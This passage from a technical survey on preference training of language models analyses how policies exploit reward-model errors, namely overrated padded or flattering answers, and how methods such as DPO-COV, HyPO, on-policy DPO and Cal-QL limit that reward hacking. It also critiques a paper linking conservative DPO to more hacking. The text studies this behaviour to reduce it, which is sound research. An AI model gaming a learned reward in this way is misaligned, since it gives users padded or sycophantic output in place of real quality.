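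Developers usually test a reward model on held-out comparisons. If the same raters labelled both these and the training comparisons, a reward model that has learned their preference for padded responses scores better on the test than one that has not. Even a test against the true reward can miss this error, because it averages over the data distribution, while policy training favors the responses that the reward model scores highest.

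In the example of concise and padded answers, suppose that padded ones make up 1% of the dataset. The reward model overrates them by 0.3 and is right about the rest, so its average error is only 0.003. But the policy that maximises this reward always writes padded answers and loses 0.2. If padded answers made up 0.1% of the dataset, the average error would be 0.0003 and the loss would still be 0.2. In a dataset of a million ratings, 0.1% is 1,000 ratings of padded answers, enough for a margin of 0.04. The lower bound is then 0.76, still above the concise answer's 0.70.

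So no single threshold for the average error is safe for every dataset. If a dataset has a limited set of responses, the loss is at most the average error divided by the share of the rarest response. With an average error of 0.003 and a rarest share of 1%, the limit is $0.003/0.01=0.3$. For a language model, the rarest possible response has a share so close to zero that the limit is too large to be useful.

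A divergence penalty reduces the damage from a reward error without correcting it. If the reference model writes padded answers 1% of the time and $\beta=0.02$, their share rises to 60% under a KL penalty but only to about 6% under the halved chi-squared penalty. The chi-squared penalty would equally limit a rare answer that really deserved a reward of 0.8. When reward errors are heavy-tailed, even a small divergence can produce a large false gain.

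### Separate terms for corrupted labels, missing data and length

If padding explains why a response scores too well, training can subtract a charge for length. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online*, combine such a charge with a pessimistic term and a term for corrupted labels. Their method, DPO-COV, minimises the average over pairs of

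$$-\log\sigma\big(m_i+\omega(|y_w|-|y_l|)+\xi_i\big)+\lambda\,\xi_i-\eta\beta\log\pi(y_w\mid x).$$

Here $m_i$ is the difference inside DPO's logistic function, $|y|$ is the length of a response in tokens, and $\xi_i\ge 0$ allows for a possible error in the label. The last term is the supervised loss from Liu and colleagues' max-min derivation.

The length term comes from training the policy on $r(x,y)-\omega|y|$ instead of $r(x,y)$. The best policy under a KL penalty then satisfies, up to a constant for each prompt,

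$$r(x,y)=\omega|y|+\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

If the preferred response is longer, length now accounts for part of the label, and the policy has to fit only the rest. Suppose the padded answer has 300 extra tokens and raters add 0.001 per token, which gives the bias of 0.3. With $\omega=0.001$, the penalty cancels the bias. With $\omega=0.0005$, it removes half, which still puts the concise answer ahead, 0.70 to 0.65. But the right $\omega$ depends on how much raters overvalue length, which cannot be determined from the preference labels. With $\omega=0.003$, an answer with 300 extra tokens would lose to the concise one even if its true reward were 0.5 higher.

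Flattery is harder to treat this way than length because detecting it reliably is harder than counting tokens. DPO-COV has no term for flattery. The supervised term does not help either, since it makes the preferred responses more likely regardless of why raters preferred them.

The allowance $\xi_i$ deals with isolated errors. For $\lambda<1$, the best value is

$$\xi_i=\max\Big\{0,\;\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}-m_i-\omega(|y_w|-|y_l|)\Big\}.$$

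When the policy disagrees with a pair's label, the allowance caps the weight DPO gives that pair at $\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.7$, a pair whose label has a 5% probability under the policy gets a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.95. Once the policy has learned a bias that runs through the whole dataset, it agrees with the biased labels, so they don't trigger the allowance.

### What the DPO-COV bound allows

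The theorem treats each distortion of a label as a shift $\xi_i^*$ in the true reward difference. For $n$ pairs, the loss against the best policy, measured by true reward minus the length and KL penalties, is at most

$$\frac{(G^2+1)(3+e^R)}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\sum_i|\xi_i^*|+5\log\frac{\mathcal N}{\delta}},$$

where $G$ is a coverage coefficient, $R$ is the largest possible reward and $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the reward class. The proof assumes that this class is convex and contains the true reward.

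Suppose ten labels out of a million have shifts of 3. The sum is 30, and it contributes $\sqrt{30/1{,}000{,}000}$, or about 0.005, before being multiplied by the factor in front. If every label instead has a shift of 0.3, the sum grows in proportion to the dataset, so the contribution stays at $\sqrt{0.3}$, or about 0.55. With $R=1$, the factor in front is at least 5.7, so a contribution of 0.55 makes the bound larger than the whole range of rewards. The guarantee therefore covers occasional corruption but not a bias in every label.

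The theorem also doesn't show that the allowance helps. It requires $\lambda$ to be at least $\sigma(R)$, but then the formula for $\xi_i$ always gives zero, because no reward difference can be lower than $-R$, so the same bound would hold without the allowance. The experiment used $\lambda=0.7$, which meets the requirement only if rewards span no more than about 0.85.

Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on about 7,000 preference pairs and compared its answers with those of a GPT-4 model. The win rates below include a correction for length.

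| Method | $\lambda$ | $\eta$ | $\omega$ | Win rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All three terms | 0.7 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 7.61% |
| Length penalty only | 1 | 0 | 0.0005 | 7.30% |
| Label allowance only | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 7.04% |
| DPO | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6.29% |
| Pessimistic term only | 1 | 0.005 | 0 | 5.50% |
| Starting model | – | – | – | 4.92% |

The length penalty accounts for most of the gain over DPO. The pessimistic term alone did worse than DPO, and the combined method uses it at a tenth of the weight. Chen and colleagues conclude that addressing all three problems together is important. But the combined method's lead over the length penalty alone is about 3 wins in 1,000 comparisons, and they report no margins of error. They also don't report response lengths or add corrupted labels to the data, so the win rates don't show whether each term fixed the problem it was meant for.

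## Continuing training on new data after a conservative start

A cautious method avoids responses that nobody has compared, whether they are good or bad. New data can show which they are, and many developers collect some, as in the online DPO stage of Apertus 1.5. The value of the new data depends on how developers collect them. If the policy only writes new responses, training can measure how far the policy has moved. If the old reward model scores those responses, its errors enter the training signal. New labels from raters add information about the true reward of the responses that the policy now favours.

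### New responses without new labels

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) compare DPO with reinforcement learning using the same labels. They prove that DPO needs data that covers every possible policy. Reinforcement learning needs coverage only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, because it measures that divergence on the policy's own fresh responses. Both results assume that the reference model wrote the responses in the dataset.

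Their counterexample has three possible responses, and both the reference model and the best policy produce only the first two. Suppose DPO's implied reward is 0.01 too low for both of these. The error cancels when the two are compared, so it does not change the loss, but both probabilities are $e^{-0.01/\beta}$ times what they should be. The missing probability goes to the third response, which is in none of the comparisons. It is 9.5% when $\beta=0.1$ and 63% when $\beta=0.01$.

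In the formal result, the reference model assigns the third response zero probability, so the KL divergence is infinite and the penalised objective is minus infinity. A language model assigns every response some probability, so in practice the penalty is finite. If the third response had a reference probability of $10^{-20}$, a policy that gave it 9.5% probability would add about 4.2 nats to the KL divergence, or a penalty of 0.42 at $\beta=0.1$.

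Reinforcement learning avoids this failure if the learned reward stays between $-R'$ and $R'$. The reference model itself pays no penalty, so the best policy cannot pay a penalty larger than its gain in learned reward:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\;\le\;\frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

This requirement is weaker than the all-policy coverage that Xiong and colleagues thought both methods needed, but it can still be demanding. With $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the limit is 20 nats. A policy within that limit could always produce a response that the reference model produces only twice in a billion samples. Song and colleagues conjecture that covering one good policy is not enough for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

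Their hybrid method, HyPO, adds the missing measurement to DPO:

$$\min_\pi\;\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The first term uses the stored pairs, and the second uses fresh responses from the current policy. HyPO needs no reward model and no new labels, though it has to generate text during training. The table shows results on TL;DR summaries with GPT-4 as the judge, averaged over three seeds.

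| Policy | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The lower divergence only confirms that the added penalty worked, so the win rates are the better evidence. The gain is clearer for the larger model, because the results for the smaller one varied by about 2.5 points between seeds. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09. HyPO also had a higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, 30.7% against 28.4% for DPO.

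HyPO still does worse than PPO on summaries. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better than the one implied by DPO. Also, unlabelled responses can only keep the policy close to the reference model, since they contain no evidence about which departures from it are improvements.

### Labels on the policy's own responses

If raters label the policy's latest responses, each round of training can improve the data for the next. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse a version of DPO that samples pairs from the current policy, obtains labels for them, trains on them and repeats. Let $r_k$ be the distance between the policy's parameters and those of the best KL-penalised policy after $k$ rounds. Leaving out logarithmic factors, their bound has the form

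$$r_{k+1}^2=\frac{c}{n}\,C(r_k),$$

where $n$ is the number of new pairs per round, $c$ is a constant, and $C(r)$ measures how well a policy at distance $r$ covers the best one. As the policy approaches the target, its samples become more informative and $C$ falls.

The next table uses $c/n=0.001$, a starting distance of 3, and the largest possible value of $C(r)$, which is $e^{2r}$. The last column shows the results of the same formula when every batch comes from the starting model.

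| Labelled batches | Fresh samples each round | Starting model only |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.060 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.033 | 0.32 |

Sampling only from the starting model would take about 377 batches to reach 0.033. But the first batch has to be large enough. With batches a fiftieth of the size, the bound after one round would be 4.5, which is worse than the starting distance, so the argument would not guarantee any improvement. Kim and colleagues also prove that no offline method can improve on the slow rate in the worst case, so the difference is not due to a weakness of DPO.

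The proof assumes that the labels follow the true preferences. If they come from a source with different preferences, the policy converges to those just as fast. New labels can correct errors from extrapolation and chance, but not a bias that the raters share.

Reward models supplied the labels in the experiments. On TL;DR, DPO with fresh pairs improved over five rounds, while DPO with five passes over the first round's pairs levelled off early and then got worse. Fresh sampling had two advantages in this comparison, since its pairs came from better policies and it had five times as many of them. On general chat, three passes over fixed data raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate from 32.0% to 41.3%. Three rounds of fresh data raised it to 39.8%, 43.2% and then 45.4%, so fresh data did better only from the second round.

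Repeated rounds can also weaken a conservative penalty. REBEL, another method in the comparison, trains the policy to match differences in reward but measures its distance from the previous round's policy instead of the original one. If every round reaches its optimum, $K$ rounds have the same effect as one round with the penalty weight divided by $K$. REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% in the fifth. A version that subtracts the reward already learned in earlier rounds kept improving and reached 44.1%. These differences are small, but they match the expected effect of a weakening penalty.

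In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested whether new labels end reward hacking. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model labelled the pairs. They then trained a new proxy reward model and optimised a 410-million-parameter policy against it. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but a little remained after the fourth round under every design, and most designs gained little after the third.

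Training each proxy reward model on the labels from all rounds so far worked much better than using only the latest labels. Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was robust, whereas policies that continued from an overoptimised checkpoint often failed to recover, even with a better reward model.

### Conservative values and the early drop

Earlier work on control tasks found that a conservative start can hurt performance when training continues. In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) trained policies with CQL, which lowers the values of actions that the data do not support, and then let the policies collect new experience. Performance often fell sharply before it improved.

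They attribute the drop to CQL's value estimates, which are far too low. Suppose the trained policy's action is really worth 80, but CQL values it at 10. The policy tries another action that is worth 30. Because that return is higher than 10, training switches to the worse action and loses 50 in true value. The policy recovers only when new experience has raised all the estimates to a realistic scale. Underestimation is harmless while it preserves the ranking of the actions, but new data upset that ranking by correcting some values before others.

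Calibrated Q-learning, or Cal-QL, sets a floor under the values. It changes one term in CQL's penalty:

$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big[\max\{Q(s,a),\,V^\mu(s)\}\big]-\mathbb E_{a\sim\mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big].$$

Here $V^\mu(s)$ is the average return of the policy that produced the data. Once a value falls below this level, the penalty stops pushing it down. If the average return in the example is 50, the good action keeps a value of about 50, so the action worth 30 no longer looks better. An action worth 60 could still look better than the good action, so the floor limits the loss but doesn't rule it out.

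The next table gives average scores over 11 navigation and manipulation tasks, where 100 is the highest possible.

| Method | Before new data | After new data |
|---|---:|---:|
| CQL | 42 | 71 |
| CQL, then training without its penalty | 42 | 29 |
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 |

On a task in which a robot hand turns a pen, CQL's score fell from 55 to 13, while Cal-QL's rose from 79 to 99. Cal-QL's floor mattered most when the offline data were narrow. On a maze dataset with only one scripted route, CQL's performance dropped and never recovered, but with varied data the two methods performed similarly.

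Later work complicates this explanation. *ANCHOR* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2026) studies online training without access to the old data. On four tasks, removing CQL's penalty at the start of online training gave equal or better final performance, the opposite of the result in the table. A likely reason is that Nakamoto and colleagues kept training on the old data as well, where untried actions can still receive inflated values. With only new data, the policy soon tries such actions, and the results correct their values.

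Cho and colleagues also added a penalty that slowed the change in values, but early collapse still occurred. Cal-QL prevented it only on some tasks. Cho and colleagues' own method uses a KL penalty that declines to zero to keep the policy close to the pretrained one at first, and it retains a small part of CQL's penalty. It had the best average final success rate over six tasks. It helped most when the pretrained policy was good, which makes sense because staying near a poor policy wastes the new data. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise bases the choice of strategy on how well the pretrained policy performs compared with the offline dataset.

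The early drop is often short. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses 24 fine-tuning runs, in which the median recovery took 12,000 steps and the longest took 38,000. Performance can recover because these tasks supply the true reward, so new experience corrects the value estimates. When a language model trains against a fixed reward model, new responses do not correct errors in the reward. An early drop in a control task is therefore a different problem from reward hacking, although both can follow a conservative start.

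### Does more conservative DPO lead to more hacking?

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, a June 2026 workshop paper, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues argue that it does. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of $\beta$, where a larger value keeps the policy closer to the reference model. They then trained each checkpoint online against three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models and measured true performance by exact answers on GSM8K. Their damage score is the gap between progress in learned reward and progress in accuracy, summed over training.

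| $\beta$ in DPO | Damage score | Disagreement between reward models |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

In Sahoo and colleagues' explanation, a larger $\beta$ reduces the policy's entropy, so its responses become less varied. The reward models then disagree more about these responses, and online training exploits their uncertainty sooner.

The statistical evidence is very weak. The paper reports a perfect rank correlation with a p-value of 0.0000, but it has only three points, and three unrelated numbers fall in increasing order one time in six. It reports no repeat runs, although the evaluation protocol in its appendix specifies at least three seeds. A power law fits the three points exactly, as any curve with three free parameters can, and the authors warn against reading much into that fit. The "optimal" $\beta$ of 1.08 is just the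 value at which the fitted damage reaches 1.5 times its level at the lowest setting.

All three $\beta$ settings are also unusually conservative. Kim and colleagues put the usual range for DPO at 0.01 to 0.1, so even the lowest setting is three times the top of that range. We can't tell from this experiment what happens when a developer raises $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.1.

The design does not isolate the effect of the starting checkpoint either, because the weight of the KL penalty during online training also scales with $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ also makes DPO change the model less, which may leave more room for the learned reward to rise afterwards. The damage score could then be higher because the checkpoint had learned less, even if narrow responses played no role.

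The score may exaggerate the differences because it divides the gain in reward by the reward at the start of online training, and a learned reward has no fixed zero point. A rise of 0.5 is a 50% gain from a starting reward of 1.0 but a 1,000% gain from 0.05. If the most conservative checkpoint's starting reward was 30% as large as the middle one's, that alone could account for the jump from 43.0 to 145.8.

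The measurements give little support to the proposed chain. The three checkpoints all have entropies between about 0.81 and 0.82. During online training, the most conservative policy gained a little entropy while the least conservative one lost some. The most conservative policy's responses were also slightly closer to the reward models' training data, although the paper's conclusion describes them as pushed away from it. Disagreement rises with $\beta$, but by only 3% between the two higher settings, while the damage score more than triples.

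The appendix contradicts the first link in the chain. Its proof concludes that entropy rises with $\beta$, whereas the argument needs it to fall. The formula it differentiates is

$$\log Z-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb E_\pi[r],$$

which omits the reference model's own log-probabilities. What remains is minus the KL divergence from the reference model. The derivation therefore shows only that a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its reference.

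Raising $\beta$ can lower or raise the best policy's entropy. Suppose there are two responses, and the better one's reward is higher by 1. If the reference model writes the better one 10% of the time, raising $\beta$ from 0.31 to 2.38 lowers the entropy from 0.58 to 0.41 nats. If it writes each response half the time, the same change raises the entropy from 0.16 to 0.67 nats.

### What a replication would need to vary

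A replication should first separate the effects of the two stages by training every DPO checkpoint online with the same set of KL weights. If hacking still increased with the offline $\beta$ at each online weight, the starting checkpoint would be the likely cause. Sahoo and colleagues call for testing five to eight values of $\beta$ spanning two orders of magnitude, as well as other models and tasks. The range should include the usual settings of $\beta$, and each combination of $\beta$ and KL weight needs several seeds.

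Plots of raw accuracy and raw learned reward would remove the problem with the division. They would also distinguish a policy whose accuracy falls from one whose accuracy stays flat while its learned reward rises. Researchers could test the explanation as well as the pattern by comparing checkpoints with equal starting accuracy but different entropy. The paper varies only DPO's $\beta$, so running χPO, or DPO with a supervised term, through the same online stage would show whether the effect extends to other conservative methods.

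No such replication appears to have been published. The closest results suggest the opposite, but they are not conclusive. In the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, the most robust starting point was the original fine-tuned model, which DPO with a very large $\beta$ would stay close to. But they collected new labels in every round, while Sahoo and colleagues kept their reward models fixed.

*Thomson* (2026), a report on the continued training of large language models, directly examines whether DPO narrows a model's responses. Its developers used two stages of DPO to prepare a model for reinforcement learning and worried that DPO might make good responses too rare to find later. They drew several responses to each held-out prompt and measured how much reward the model could reach as the number of draws grew. The DPO checkpoint reached higher reward than its starting model at every number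 of draws and on every group of tasks. DPO therefore did not narrow that model in a harmful way, but the test did not compare values of $\beta$ or measure reward hacking during the reinforcement learning that followed.
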